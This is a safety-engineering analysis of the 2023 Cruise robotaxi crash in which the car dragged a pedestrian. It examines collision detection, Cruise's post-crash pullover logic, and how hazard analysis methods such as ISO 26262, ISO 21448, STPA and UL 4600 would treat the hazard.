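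If the robotaxi had working sensors of this kind, those at the front left should have reacted most strongly when the bumper hit the pedestrian. Cruise blacked out the list of collision hardware, so it is unknown whether the robotaxi had them. The application also mentions that an object on the road can become attached to a car and be dragged along, giving a plastic bag and a tree branch as examples.

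The abstract of another Cruise patent, filed on August 24, 2023 and also on Justia, describes a car that sends any sensor reading that suggests an impact to a remote computing system and receives routing instructions in return. On October 2, the Cruise car pulled over without waiting for instructions.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has also applied to patent a way to recognize collisions too gentle for conventional crash systems (Josephs, Bates et al., 2022, *Low-Energy Impact Collision Detection*). Continental, a parts supplier, has shown a sensor that distinguishes knocks, dents and scratches by their sound. It is meant partly for automated parking, where a low-speed impact triggers an immediate emergency stop, according to Fierce Electronics' *Contact sensor uses sound to detect low-speed impacts*. This rule is much simpler than Cruise's because it doesn't depend on which side of the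 car was hit. It is also easier to adopt in a parking lot, where a stationary car blocks very little.

### Missing error rates

The patents and applications explain how contact detection could work, but none gives a rate of missed collisions, false alarms or wrongly located impacts. No robotaxi developer appears to have released such figures for the cars it operates.

Cruise comes closest to an admission in its own application, *Vehicle Surface Impact Detection*, which says that systems relying on cameras and lidar have "relatively high false positive rates" but gives no number and names no system. Each false alarm summons a remote operator, which becomes expensive across a large fleet. Suppose a car touches something once in 100,000 miles and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 miles. Then 100 of every 101 alarms would be false. A company in that position has good reason to raise the alarm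 threshold or let the car handle apparently minor impacts by itself, and both choices make it more likely that a real injury gets the wrong response.

Cruise published one estimate after the crash. Its engineers spent about three weeks searching the company's historical driving data and running simulations, and concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the detection software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to the recall report, the problem could arise when a car hits a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path.

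The recall covered 950 units of the driving system. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the estimate would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years. The estimate measures how often the whole chain of events might happen, which may be rare mostly because a car seldom meets a person lying in the road. To judge how reliably the software behaves when that does happen, one would need to know how many such impacts Cruise simulated and how often the software placed them on the wrong side of the car. The recall report gives neither number.

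## Did Cruise's hazard analysis leave out the moments after a crash?

Cruise designed a response to collisions. It is harder to establish whether the company had analyzed how that response could hurt someone, because neither the company nor any regulator has published Cruise's hazard analysis.

To cover a hazard, an analysis must name it, trace what could lead to it, and give reasons to believe the design prevents it or makes it acceptably unlikely. Having a response ready is not enough. The hazard here is that the car moves while someone is under it or caught against it.

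### What Cruise had planned for

Cruise's collision protocol, which included an emergency stop for frontal impacts with a person, is the best evidence that the company had thought about the period after impact. Exponent also reviewed Cruise documents on the parameters of the collision response and on the reasons for its criteria for where a car could pull over.

Cruise's protocol treated every object other than a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable road user. This rule looks like the product of a safety analysis. Someone at Cruise evidently asked what would happen if the software could not identify what the car had hit, and chose the cautious assumption. The legible parts of the protocol contain no similar rule for cases where the software cannot determine which part of the car was hit. Cruise could have treated every uncertain location as a frontal impact, which would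 have kept the car still on October 2, provided that the software detected the uncertainty.

The documents on pullover areas are weaker evidence. According to Exponent, the pullover maneuver let a car move away from active traffic "after a triggering event", which could mean a failed sensor or a collision. Cruise blacked out the passage that follows. The legible part shows that the company had justified where a car could stop, which is a separate question from whether it should move at all near an injured person.

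Exponent also quotes Cruise's own safety report of November 2022, which defines a degraded state as "the presence of one or more latched failures", meaning faults that the system has registered and not yet cleared. Under that definition, hitting a person does not put the car in a degraded state unless the impact breaks something. The scheme therefore could not have held the car still on October 2 until the dragging had caused a wheel sensor fault, so any protection for the pedestrian had to come from the collision protocol.

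### What Cruise's staff said afterward

Koopman mistakenly cites two phrases from Cruise's staff, "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical", as comments on the impracticality of tracking the pedestrian in this crash. The messages, which Luu transcribed from images in the Quinn Emanuel report, are about something else. If Koopman were right, the phrases would suggest that Cruise had considered the difficulty of locating a struck person and dismissed it.

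After the October 3 meeting with California's DMV, Alicia Fenrick, Cruise's deputy general counsel, called it "a little unrealistic" to expect the car to predict another vehicle's hit-and-run and brake for it. Prashanthi Raman, the company's vice president of global government affairs, replied that the officials "tend to ask insane hypotheticals", and Fenrick agreed. Neither woman was an engineer describing a hazard analysis, and they were not discussing how to find a person after the robotaxi's own impact. Fenrick then raised a "bigger concern", that no regulator had really noticed the car moving after it rolled over the pedestrian.

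The remarks are still awkward for the company because GM said in a 2018 safety report that its cars routinely made "stacked predictions" about how other road users would affect one another, such as a turning driver yielding to a pedestrian in a crosswalk. It might be reasonable to expect such software to account for a driver who doesn't yield. But that criticism concerns the first impact and is little evidence of what Cruise had analyzed for the period after it.

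The notes for Cruise's meeting with NHTSA show that, less than twelve hours after the crash, Matthew Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, proposed to explain that the software had detected a minor collision, "so design response is a permissible lane pullover". The notes also include advice not to use the word "minor" with the regulator. In a separate list of prepared answers, Fenrick was to tell NHTSA that Cruise had "not identified a fault in AV response".

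Wood's explanation suggests that Cruise deliberately programmed its cars to pull over after collisions that the software rated as less severe. It does not show whether the people who wrote that rule studied what would happen if the rating was wrong, or assumed that a collision rated minor would be minor.

During the meeting, someone said that a car with a pedestrian under it should never move. Quinn Emanuel found that some attendees attributed the remark to Wood and others to a NHTSA official. The remark was probably about keeping the car still for the rescuers. But nobody seems to have disputed it, although Cruise's cars had a pullover maneuver that was safe only if nobody was underneath.

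### Was the hazard knowable?

Federal guidance did not draw attention to the moments after a crash. NHTSA's 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* includes an element called "Post-Crash Behavior", but it concerns returning a car to service. Companies were to have a documented process for this, and a car with damaged sensors or safety controls was not to drive itself until repaired. NHTSA's fact sheet *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety* describes the element more broadly, as also covering how a vehicle "should perform after a crash", but the element itself gives no instructions for the moments after impact.

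The 2016 policy also lists sample driving skills, including moving out of the travel lane to park and responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. The list does not include checking for a person beneath the car.

The 2017 guidance suggested moving the vehicle off the roadway after a crash but, like the earlier policy, did not mention trapped people. Its advice on crash avoidance referred companies to "pre-crash scenarios" such as loss of control, lane changes and head-on travel. NHTSA encouraged companies to consider a hazard analysis, and its list of design concerns included "undesirable control actions", which could cover a wrongly chosen pullover. But the guidance was voluntary. Companies did not have to submit a safety self-assessment, and NHTSA did not approve those it received.

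A company could therefore have followed both documents and still overlooked someone under the car. A company that treated the 2017 element as a checklist would even have found some encouragement to have the car pull over.

NHTSA came closer to the problem in a passage on ethics in its 2016 policy. It warned that protecting one person may sometimes put another at risk, and that software can resolve such a conflict without anyone intending it to. It asked companies to make these choices "consciously and intentionally". Its example was a conflict between the occupants of two cars, but the same reasoning applies to a pullover after a crash, which protects approaching drivers and any passengers (the Cruise car had none on October 2) at some risk to the person the car has just hit.

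GM claimed in 2018 that its work with Cruise "fully addresses" all twelve elements of the 2017 guidance, including post-crash behavior. It described its safety process as covering both how the vehicle stays safe when a part breaks and how it drives safely when nothing is broken. GM used several established hazard analysis methods to address both. If something malfunctioned, the vehicle could fall back to driving more slowly or pulling over and stopping.

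The report also set two thresholds for safety. The first required the car to operate safely despite any single malfunction, any plausible pair of malfunctions, or several with a common cause. The dragging required two errors, a misjudged impact location and a mislabeled lane edge. But the software was working as built when it misjudged the location, so an engineer looking for failed components might not have counted that error. The second required safe driving behavior over a "statistically meaningful experience", which suits ordinary driving better than a maneuver the car performs only after hitting someone.

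GM and Cruise thus had the methods to find this hazard, and their public statements do not show whether anyone applied them to it.

The absence of official advice is a weak excuse. Cars hit pedestrians, and some of those people end up under the car. Cruise also knew that its own cars would drive on after some collisions. An analyst could have seen the danger just by combining these facts. A patent filed in 2020 had already described the difficulty of sensing people so close to the car.

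People outside the design team recognized the problem quickly. On the morning after the crash, before its meeting with Cruise, NHTSA asked whether the car or the remote staff could tell that the pedestrian was trapped underneath. A Cruise employee who first saw the full video that afternoon recalled thinking, "what the hell, why is the car moving again". Both already knew that a car had hit someone, which made the danger easier to see, but hazard analysts have the same advantage because they assume that something bad has happened and ask what comes next.

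### Three readings of the record

Cruise may never have listed the hazard. The legible parts of Exponent's analysis don't mention a person under the car as a danger that the protocol was meant to control. The hazard could have gone unnoticed because the pullover had a broad purpose. If one group of engineers approved the maneuver for breakdowns and another adopted it for collisions, each could have assumed that the other had checked whether it was safe with someone on the ground. This is conjecture, but such oversights are common when one function serves several purposes.

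The emergency stop counts against this reading. Cruise had its cars stay put after a frontal impact with a person, so it had probably considered that the person might be lying in front of the wheels or under them. But Cruise could have had other reasons for the stop, such as possible damage to the forward sensors or a wish to leave the scene undisturbed. It may also have listed the hazard for frontal impacts and never considered it for side impacts.

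A better explanation is that Cruise knew of the hazard and relied on impact classification to control it. The protocol would then have been adequate whenever the software located the impact correctly, but Cruise would not have analyzed what happened when it didn't. This explanation fits the emergency stop, the caution about unknown objects and Wood's account of the pullover as the designed response. It also fits the recall report, which describes cars pulling over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". Cruise evidently believed it had always intended the car to stay still in such cases. But the company wrote the report after the crash, when it had good reason to present the problem as a narrow software defect.

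Koopman's criticisms fit this explanation, although he does not claim to know what the hazard analysis contained. He calls Cruise's choices about automation after a collision overly aggressive, and considers pursuing a minimal risk condition (MRC) inadequate in complex situations. He also argues that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to the vast majority of adverse events, including those that other people cause. A safeguard that depends on classifying the impact correctly does not meet that standard, because the classification is most likely to be wrong in a confusing crash.

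The remaining possibility is that Cruise listed the hazard, considered a wrong classification and accepted the risk as too small to matter. Its defense after the crash did rest partly on rarity. In the answers it prepared for NHTSA, Cruise argued that nobody could reasonably expect another driver to hit a pedestrian and throw her over the car into the robotaxi's lane. According to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), "the rarity of the circumstances" was why Cruise needed three weeks to find out whether the problem could recur.

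Those three weeks are evidence that Cruise had not deliberately accepted the risk. If Cruise had estimated the danger earlier, it should have had a figure and the reasoning behind it on file, but it began to assess the safety risk only on October 23, after the three weeks had passed. According to Luu's notes, the safety and engineering teams asked the day after the crash whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and Cruise's chief executive and chief operating officer refused. A team that had knowingly accepted the risk would have been less likely to ask, though a serious injury can change people's minds about a risk they had accepted.

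The argument that the event was rare also defines it too narrowly. The Nissan made the October 2 crash unusual, but by Cruise's account, the defect requires only a pedestrian low on the ground in the robotaxi's path, not a second car. That person might have tripped, fallen off a bicycle or collapsed.

Cruise's record shows that a danger can be very rare per mile and still be a serious possibility once a collision has happened. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). October 2 is almost certainly among the five, and if so, the car dragged the person in one of five collisions. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about half a percent to about 70 percent.

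An analyst could also have underestimated the risk by treating related problems as independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that one pedestrian collision in 10 leaves the person on the ground against or under the car, and that the software gets the location of the impact wrong in one collision in 100. If the two problems are independent, both happen in one collision in 1,000. But the lidar is most likely to lose track of people who are on the ground. If every mislocated impact involves someone on the ground, both happen in one collision in 100, ten times as often.

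Cruise most likely foresaw that a car should not move with a person under it, and relied on its impact classification to prevent this. If so, "unanalyzed" describes the failure of that safeguard better than it describes the hazard itself. It is also possible that nobody listed the hazard. The explanation with the least support is that Cruise deliberately accepted the risk because it was rare, since all the known evidence about rarity dates from after the crash.

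### The records that would decide it

Neither published investigation was designed to answer this question. Quinn Emanuel left Cruise's safety processes to "those with engineering and technical safety expertise". Exponent had that expertise but said Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology were beyond its scope. Its engineers read some of the relevant design documents to find the cause of one crash, but they did not assess whether the analysis behind the design was complete.

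A few internal records could settle most of the matter, provided that they date from before the crash.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The list of hazards, with the date of each entry | Whether Cruise had named movement with a person under or against the car, and for which maneuvers |
| The unredacted severity and response tables | Whether any side impact with a person led to an emergency stop, and how the software handled a doubtful location |
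| Requirements and test results for locating impacts | Whether anyone had measured how often the software was wrong, particularly with people on the ground |
| Decisions to accept remaining risks | Whether someone had estimated this risk and approved it |

Cruise's hazard list alone could show that the company had considered the danger. Determining whether it wrongly trusted its software or knowingly took the risk would also require the test results and the risk decisions.

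Smith grants that some of what Cruise blacked out would interest competitors, but he thinks this is a poor reason for hiding it in these circumstances. He takes no position on the hazard analysis. He objects to summarizing the crash as a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, because that omits the driver who hit her and fled, but he writes that the automated driving system "clearly failed".

Regulators may have seen more than the public has. In its account of the permit suspension, Quinn Emanuel lists Cruise's "full analysis" of whether the car's movement after its first stop posed an unreasonable risk, apparently as something the DMV wanted from the company. Such an analysis would have been written after the crash, but it might cite earlier work. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2025, noting that the recall was meant to correct "safety defects in the post-collision behavior" of the system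 and that Cruise had ceased operating. NHTSA did not say in its two-page summary whether investigators ever examined the original hazard analysis.

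## How do hazard analysis methods treat crashed and degraded vehicles?

Cruise's hazard analysis is unpublished, but the standard methods are public, and anyone can apply them to the hazard of a vehicle moving while a person is under it or against it. Two of the main methods are standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers electronics and software that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but cannot handle a situation. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a technique from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is used to find unsafe commands, whatever their cause.

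### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, engineers list a system's functions, imagine how each could malfunction, and pair each malfunction with a situation in which it could hurt someone. They then rate each pair on three scales. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* lists the classes on each scale. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is the likelihood of being in the situation, from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

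The ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously the company must develop and check the function. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Functions that fall below A need only ordinary quality management.

For a person under a robotaxi, severity is S3, because a car of nearly two tonnes can kill someone it drags or runs over even at low speed. Controllability usually describes what a driver could do to prevent the harm, and a robotaxi has no driver. The consultancy Kugler Maag points out that the rating can also include what other people could do, such as a pedestrian jumping out of the way. Controllability is C3 here, because someone pinned beneath a car can't get out of the way and no remote assistant could have intervened in the twentieth of a second before the Cruise car moved off.

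That leaves exposure, which decides the result.

| Exposure | How often the vehicle is in the situation | ASIL with S3 and C3 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than once a year for most drivers | A |
| E2 | A few times a year, or under 1 percent of driving time | B |
| E3 | Once a month or more, or 1 to 10 percent of driving time | C |
| E4 | On almost every drive, or over 10 percent of driving time | D |

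A sum of 7 across the three class numbers gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A situation rated E0 needs no ASIL.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robotaxi averages 15 mph and hits a pedestrian once every million miles, and that one in ten of those pedestrians is trapped under or against the car for 15 minutes. The car drives for about 67,000 hours between pedestrian collisions, so it spends less than one two-millionth of its time with someone trapped. At 50,000 miles a year, it traps someone once in 200 years. The exposure is E1, so the hazard gets ASIL A, though an analyst might even be tempted to choose E0.

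Once the car has hit a pedestrian, however, there is a one in ten chance that someone is under or against it. If the analyst applied the same percentages to the period after such a collision, the exposure would be on the border between E3 and E4, and the hazard would get a rating of ASIL C or D.

E1 is the conventional rating, since the exposure classes refer to the vehicle's operation as a whole. It is also reasonable, because a danger that arises once in 200 years of driving will hurt fewer people than one that arises every day. But exposure describes one vehicle, and the standard does not let analysts raise the rating because a company operates many vehicles. With the figures above, a fleet of 950 cars, the number of driving systems in Cruise's recall, would trap someone about five times a year.

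A low ASIL is also a poor guide to how reliable a collision response should be, because that reliability matters only once the car has hit something. ISO 26262 was adapted from an industrial standard, IEC 61508, which has a separate scale for functions that seldom operate, such as emergency shutdowns. That scale is based on the probability that a function fails when it is needed. If, hypothetically, the software misjudged one impact in 100, the response would reach only the lowest of the scale's four levels, however rarely the car hit anyone.

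### A standard for malfunctions

A higher ASIL might not have helped the pedestrian, because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and nothing in the Cruise car had malfunctioned. Engineers often meet a strict ASIL by adding backup parts and fault detection. A second lidar in the same place would have had the same poor view of a person near the bumper, and a fault monitor would have detected no fault in either one.

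A worked example that the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center prepared for NHTSA shows the limits of ISO 26262's scope. Volpe applied the standard to automated lane centering, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. For cars in which nobody has to watch the road, it rated all five hazards it found at ASIL D. But it excluded perception failures and poor lighting unless an electronic malfunction caused them, and wrote that other causes needed additional analysis.

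Cruise could still have identified the hazard through an ISO 26262 analysis. An analyst might have considered a faulty motor controller that applies power without a command, and then asked who could be in the way. The resulting safety goal, that the car must not move with someone beneath it, would apply whatever caused the movement. But the available guidance did little to lead analysts to this hazard. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a rating method and example results only for "collision-related hazards" of systems that control a car's motion.

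ISO 26262 does not prescribe a method for finding hazards. In the lane-centering example for NHTSA, Volpe used STPA together with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts combine each function with guidewords such as "loss of function", "intermittent" and "not requested". For a collision response, the hazards they find depend largely on how they word the function. If the function is "hold the car still after a collision", then "intermittent" gives a car that stops and moves off again, as happened on October 2. If it is "move the car out of traffic after a collision", then "loss of function" gives a car stuck in its lane. An analyst who started with the second wording might add protections to ensure that the car always pulled over.

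Volpe also used failure mode and effects analysis, which works upward from individual functions. An analyst who listed "find which side of the car was hit" as a function would soon list "wrong side" as a possible failure, and then see that it would make the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. However, the analyst would have to count a wrong answer from working software as a failure.

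### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. Koopman cites it for the concept of a functional insufficiency. The insufficiency may be in the specification, when the designers' rules leave out a case, or in performance, when a sensor or algorithm is not capable enough. It does no harm until the vehicle meets a triggering condition, the feature of a scenario that sets off the hazardous behavior.

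The October 2 crash fits this scheme well, with the pullover as the hazardous behavior. The performance insufficiency was the lidar's poor view of a person lying close to the bumper, which gave the software an inaccurate track. The specification insufficiency was a rule that sent the car to the curb after a side impact, apparently without a check for anyone underneath. The triggering condition was a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, which is almost exactly how Cruise described the problem in its recall report.

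An analyst could have reached the same result before the crash by starting with the lidar. In ordinary driving, the area right next to the bumper matters little, because anything there has usually been in view for several seconds. But a collision response runs only when something is in that area. Cruise therefore relied on lidar tracks to locate an impact when the lidar was least able to supply them.

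An analyst can also start with the maneuver and ask what must be true for it to be safe. A pullover is safe for the person the car has hit only if nobody is under the car, caught on it or lying in its way. The analyst then asks how the software would check each condition, and finds that it uses the impact location as a proxy for all three.

ISO 21448 introduces exposure, the likelihood of a scenario, later in the analysis than ISO 26262 does. A hazard initially stays in the analysis if it can injure someone and people cannot generally control it. The company considers exposure when it sets the rate of harm it will accept and decides how much evidence it needs. A rare but severe hazard is therefore less likely to get a low priority before anyone has studied it.

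The standard also divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until the evidence suggests that few remain. The difficulty of sensing objects within inches of a car was already publicly known, but a developer who had never considered how it could affect a pullover would still have had an unknown hazardous scenario. Ordinary driving would be a slow way to discover it, since federal investigators counted only five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians.

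### The command to move

STPA treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, look for commands that could create a hazard, and work out why a controller might give them.

The ADS is the controller in a robotaxi's main loop. It sends commands to the motor, brakes and steering, which move the car along a street with people on it. It then uses measurements from the lidar, cameras, wheel-speed sensors and collision hardware to update its process model, its internal picture of the car and its surroundings, and selects the next command. In a slower loop, remote assistants receive video and can send back instructions, but on October 2 that loop was too slow to keep the car from moving off.

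The unsafe control action is that the ADS applies propulsion while a person is under or against the car. Analysts find such actions by asking of each command what happens if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon or too late. An analyst who asks this about the brakes can also describe October 2 as an emergency stop that the ADS ended too soon, after a twentieth of a second.

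Volpe's example for NHTSA adds a step that suits this hazard. The analysts list the circumstances that could make a command safe or unsafe, and then go through every combination. For propulsion from a standstill, there might be three:

- whether a collision has just happened (yes or no)
- where the nearest person is (clear of the car, under or against it, or unknown)
- whether the car is in a live traffic lane (yes or no)

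These give 12 combinations (2 × 3 × 2). Moving is unsafe in the four with a person under or against the car, and potentially unsafe in the two where a collision has just happened and the person's position is unknown. Volpe used an algorithm to condense such lists, but this one is short enough to condense by hand. The ADS must not apply propulsion while a person is under or against the car, and must not apply it after a collision until it has determined the person's position.

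Neither rule depends on whether the car is blocking traffic. That becomes relevant when the analyst examines the opposite error, in which the ADS fails to move a car that is stopped in a live lane with nobody beneath it. STPA lists both errors without ranking their severity, so the engineers can see that a rule against one may cause the other.

The next step is to ask why the ADS would apply propulsion with someone under the car. On October 2, its process model contained two errors. The ADS had classified the collision as a side impact, based on a track that no longer matched the woman's position, and it had wrongly determined from the map that the car had not yet reached the outermost lane.

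An analyst would also ask what feedback could have corrected the first belief. One candidate was the side camera's view of the woman's legs, but Koopman writes that the developers had apparently not trained the software on images of legs protruding from under the car. The software could not use the correct information the camera was already supplying, so adding another camera would not have solved the problem.

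STPA can cover people as well as software. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. In an STPA diagram, the safety driver is a controller that can feel a bump and press the brake. If the driver is removed, the analyst has to ask which other part of the system receives the same feedback and can act on it in time. In the Cruise car, the ADS was the only controller fast enough, and its model of the situation was wrong.

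One of Koopman's lessons from the crash resembles the second rule above. He writes that the position of all vulnerable road users, including any who may be under the car, "should be unambiguous before any vehicle movement is attempted." An STPA that included the "unknown" column could have produced that requirement before the crash.

### Cruise's five degraded states

Analysts also have to consider vehicles that are no longer fully working. Cruise's safety report of November 2022, which Exponent reproduces, ranks such vehicles by number, and a higher number means the car has less driving ability left.

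| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Something harmless that needs a service visit | Keeps working for the rest of the shift |
| DS2 | Part of a safety system, but tolerably | Finishes its trip, under stricter driving limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| DS3 | Something that puts its ability to drive or to stop safely at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
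| DS4 | Some of its primary self-driving functions | Uses backup functions to slow gradually, steering out of high-risk areas such as intersections |
| DS5 | All of its primary self-driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane |

Every degraded state begins with a failure inside the vehicle, so a car with no internal fault counts as undegraded even with a person beneath it. The robotaxi met that description for the first four seconds of the dragging, until the wheel fault.

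The scale also ties movement to driving ability, so the more a car can still do, the farther it may travel before it stops. It stops promptly in its lane only in DS5, when the primary functions are gone. A car with someone underneath needs the DS5 response even if every part of it works. "Person under the car" would not fit easily into the list of faults, because the scale has no level for a car that can drive but shouldn't.

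Cruise had a separate protocol for collisions and did not intend the scale to cover them. But this separation is reasonable only if the collision protocol works.

A pullover also needs its own hazard analysis, because it is a safety measure and safety measures can create hazards. In the lane-centering example, Volpe advised NHTSA that once engineers have chosen their safety measures, they should analyze the system again to check that the measures are adequate and do not introduce new hazards. One such measure in the example is the car's response when a driver stops paying attention. Some cars switch off lane centering and stop, while others switch it off but continue to control their speed. The second kind keeps moving with nobody reliably steering. Cruise's pullover needed this second analysis too, done separately for cars with a failed part and for cars that had just hit someone.

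### What standards and best practices say about crashed vehicles

UL 4600, a safety-case standard from 2020, is the broadest of several newer documents that deal with automated vehicles as a whole. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard addresses the loss of a human operator who could respond to faults, but sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. The Robot Report lists incident response among the standard's topics, under dependability.

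Under each requirement, UL 4600 lists matters to consider, called "prompt elements". According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, developers have to address only those that matter to their vehicle, and the lists are meant to keep them from overlooking one. This addresses the weakness of methods that depend on an analyst's imagination. The scope text, reproduced by GlobalSpec, gives the unusually demanding example of a fire scene where victims and rescuers are moving about without regard to normal traffic patterns and injured people are calling robotaxis to take them to urgent care. A developer who took that example seriously would have to consider people lying close to the car. But the standard has no pass mark, so with a good enough supporting argument, the developer could still conclude that the car may pull over.

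ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* treats it as complementary to UL 4600, which supplies the structure of the argument, while ISO/TS 5083 adds risk criteria and layers of verification. ISO published the document in April 2025 (*Road vehicles*, 2025), too late for Cruise. It exempts systems already in operation or under development, and ISO had already marked it for revision by that December.

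ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a framework for choosing scenarios to test mainly whether an automated vehicle avoids reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. That criterion does not cover what the vehicle does after contact. If Exponent is right that the first impact on October 2 may have been unavoidable, a car could have met the criterion that day regardless of what it did afterward.

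AVSC's March 2025 best practice on immediate post-crash behavior addresses the problem most directly. It divides a crash into five stages and concentrates on the one just after impact. It recommends how to make decisions in that stage and how to evaluate the vehicle's behavior, and it uses scenarios to explain three factors that the right behavior depends on. Treating this period as a separate stage improves on Cruise's scale, because a car can have just crashed without any of its parts having failed.

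The group's other recent documents cover related topics. AVSC (2024) classifies interactions between rescuers and driverless cars as direct, indirect or informational, and recommends an interaction plan. This guidance helps once rescuers have arrived, but the Cruise car did its damage in the first nine seconds. AVSC's December 2025 taxonomy standardizes the terms for stopped vehicles. All three documents are voluntary, and the two from 2025 came after the crash.

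### Published analyses

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the October 2 crash using STPA or CAST, a related method for investigating accidents. The closest published work is by Koopman, who combined the timelines in the Exponent and Quinn Emanuel reports and drew safety lessons from them. He did not draw a control structure or list unsafe commands, but several of his findings, such as the lost track, the unused camera images and the failure to wait for remote staff, are the kind of causes that CAST is designed to find.

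Published research on STPA has paid much attention to preventing collisions. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of the method's use on systems with machine-learned parts, cites one study that compares four hazard analysis methods on automatic emergency braking and another on collision hazards among mobile robots. Comparing the same four methods on a pullover after a crash would better show how they treat crashed vehicles.

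Koopman and Widen (2024) trace part of the problem to the definitions of safety terms. Their example is a vehicle that immobilizes itself to reduce the risk of a crash and thereby blocks emergency vehicles. They argue that current terminology does not primarily address that kind of loss. The Cruise car failed in the opposite way, by moving when it should have stayed put. An analyst who thinks of safety only as the absence of crashes could miss either failure.

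### Which method would have found the hazard?

STPA would have been the most likely method to expose the danger of a wrongly chosen pullover. An analyst who examines the command to move has to ask when moving is unsafe, and then how the software's model of the situation could be wrong at that moment. STPA can identify a hazard even when no part fails, and it does not rank rare events lower. However, it produces a long list with no built-in order of importance, so a busy team might still set this item aside.

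The result depends on the losses analysts define at the start. STPA allows any injury or death to count as a loss, but Volpe's example for NHTSA lists only one, "occurrence of a vehicle crash". An analyst using that definition for a robotaxi could have followed every step correctly and still missed the dragging, because the crash had already occurred.

Applying ISO 21448 would probably have revealed the same problem if Cruise had treated its collision response as a driving function with its own triggering conditions. The sensor limitation was known, and the analyst would only have needed to ask which functions depended on it. A company that applied the standard mainly to normal driving would have had less reason to ask that question.

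ISO 26262 was the least likely to reveal the flaw. Analysts using it would have had to list "stopped after hitting someone" as one of the car's operating situations, and even then they would have been looking for a broken part. A written prompt to consider a person under the vehicle, of the kind UL 4600 provides, would have helped them most.

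## Can scenario testing cover what a learned driving system does after a crash?

A hazard analysis finds only the dangers that someone thinks to look for. Companies also run the driving software through chosen situations, mostly in simulation, and this scenario testing sometimes reveals a danger that nobody had listed. How much it could have revealed before October 2 depends partly on which of the car's decisions followed written rules and which the software had learned from examples. Engineers can check each branch of a written rule, but they have to judge a learned model mainly by how it behaves on the inputs they try.

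### What Cruise's software had learned

Exponent's analysis for Cruise describes the car's motion prediction as an "end-to-end deep learning-based" model. The model took in tracked objects and information about the scene and produced a likely path for each object, which the planner could use to yield or change course. "End-to-end" describes only this component, since the car had separate systems for perception, prediction and planning. The object recognition software had probably learned from examples too, as such software usually does, but Cruise blacked out most of that description.

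The ranked severity levels and prescribed maneuvers suggest that engineers wrote the rule for choosing a post-collision response. Nothing in the legible text indicates that a network learned from examples to pull over after a side impact. The redacted text could still describe a learned component, such as one that estimates severity.

On this reading, the dragging began when a written rule acted on a bad estimate from the perception system. Testing the rule alone would not have exposed the problem. The legible text lists two groups of objects and four sides of the car, which makes eight combinations before accounting for severity. An engineer could have tested all eight in an afternoon, and the rule could have passed every test, because pulling over was the intended response to some side impacts. The flaw would appear only in a test that also simulated the sensors and put a person where the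 lidar could barely detect them.

### Two other road users on a collision course

The planner's limits mattered before the first impact. It checked whether the Nissan and the pedestrian would conflict with the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would conflict with each other. Exponent does not explain why the planner didn't make that second check.

A planner's main job is to keep its own car clear of others, so it compares each predicted path with the car's own. With 50 road users nearby, that takes 50 comparisons. Checking all of them against each other takes another 1,225 (50 × 49 / 2). A modern computer can manage that many, so limited computing power is a weak explanation for leaving out these checks.

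The risk of false alarms is probably a better one. People in traffic constantly move along paths that would meet if nobody adjusted, but a pedestrian hurries or a driver brakes, and they avoid a collision. A car that braked for every such pair would often brake unnecessarily.

Even if the planner had accounted for the collision, predicting the pedestrian's motion afterward would have been difficult, because a model trained on ordinary traffic has many examples of people walking but few of people thrown off the roof of a car. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, the ADS put her speed at about 2.6 mph. Koopman concludes that automating a car's actions after a collision requires "somewhat different prediction capabilities during and after collision." A company would have to train and test those capabilities separately, and the common test tools offer little help.

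### Where the tests stop

Scenario testing can miss what a driving system does after a crash, partly because of the lists from which engineers draw their scenarios. NHTSA's *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* (2007) sorts crashes by how the vehicles were moving and by the critical event immediately beforehand. It used 2004 data from a national crash database and was meant to help researchers prioritize problems. It leaves out the aftermath, which makes sense for research on preventing crashes. But CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, bases the traffic scenarios of its public leaderboard on this typology. A test suite built from such a list covers the events leading up to many kinds of crash, but not necessarily what happens afterward.

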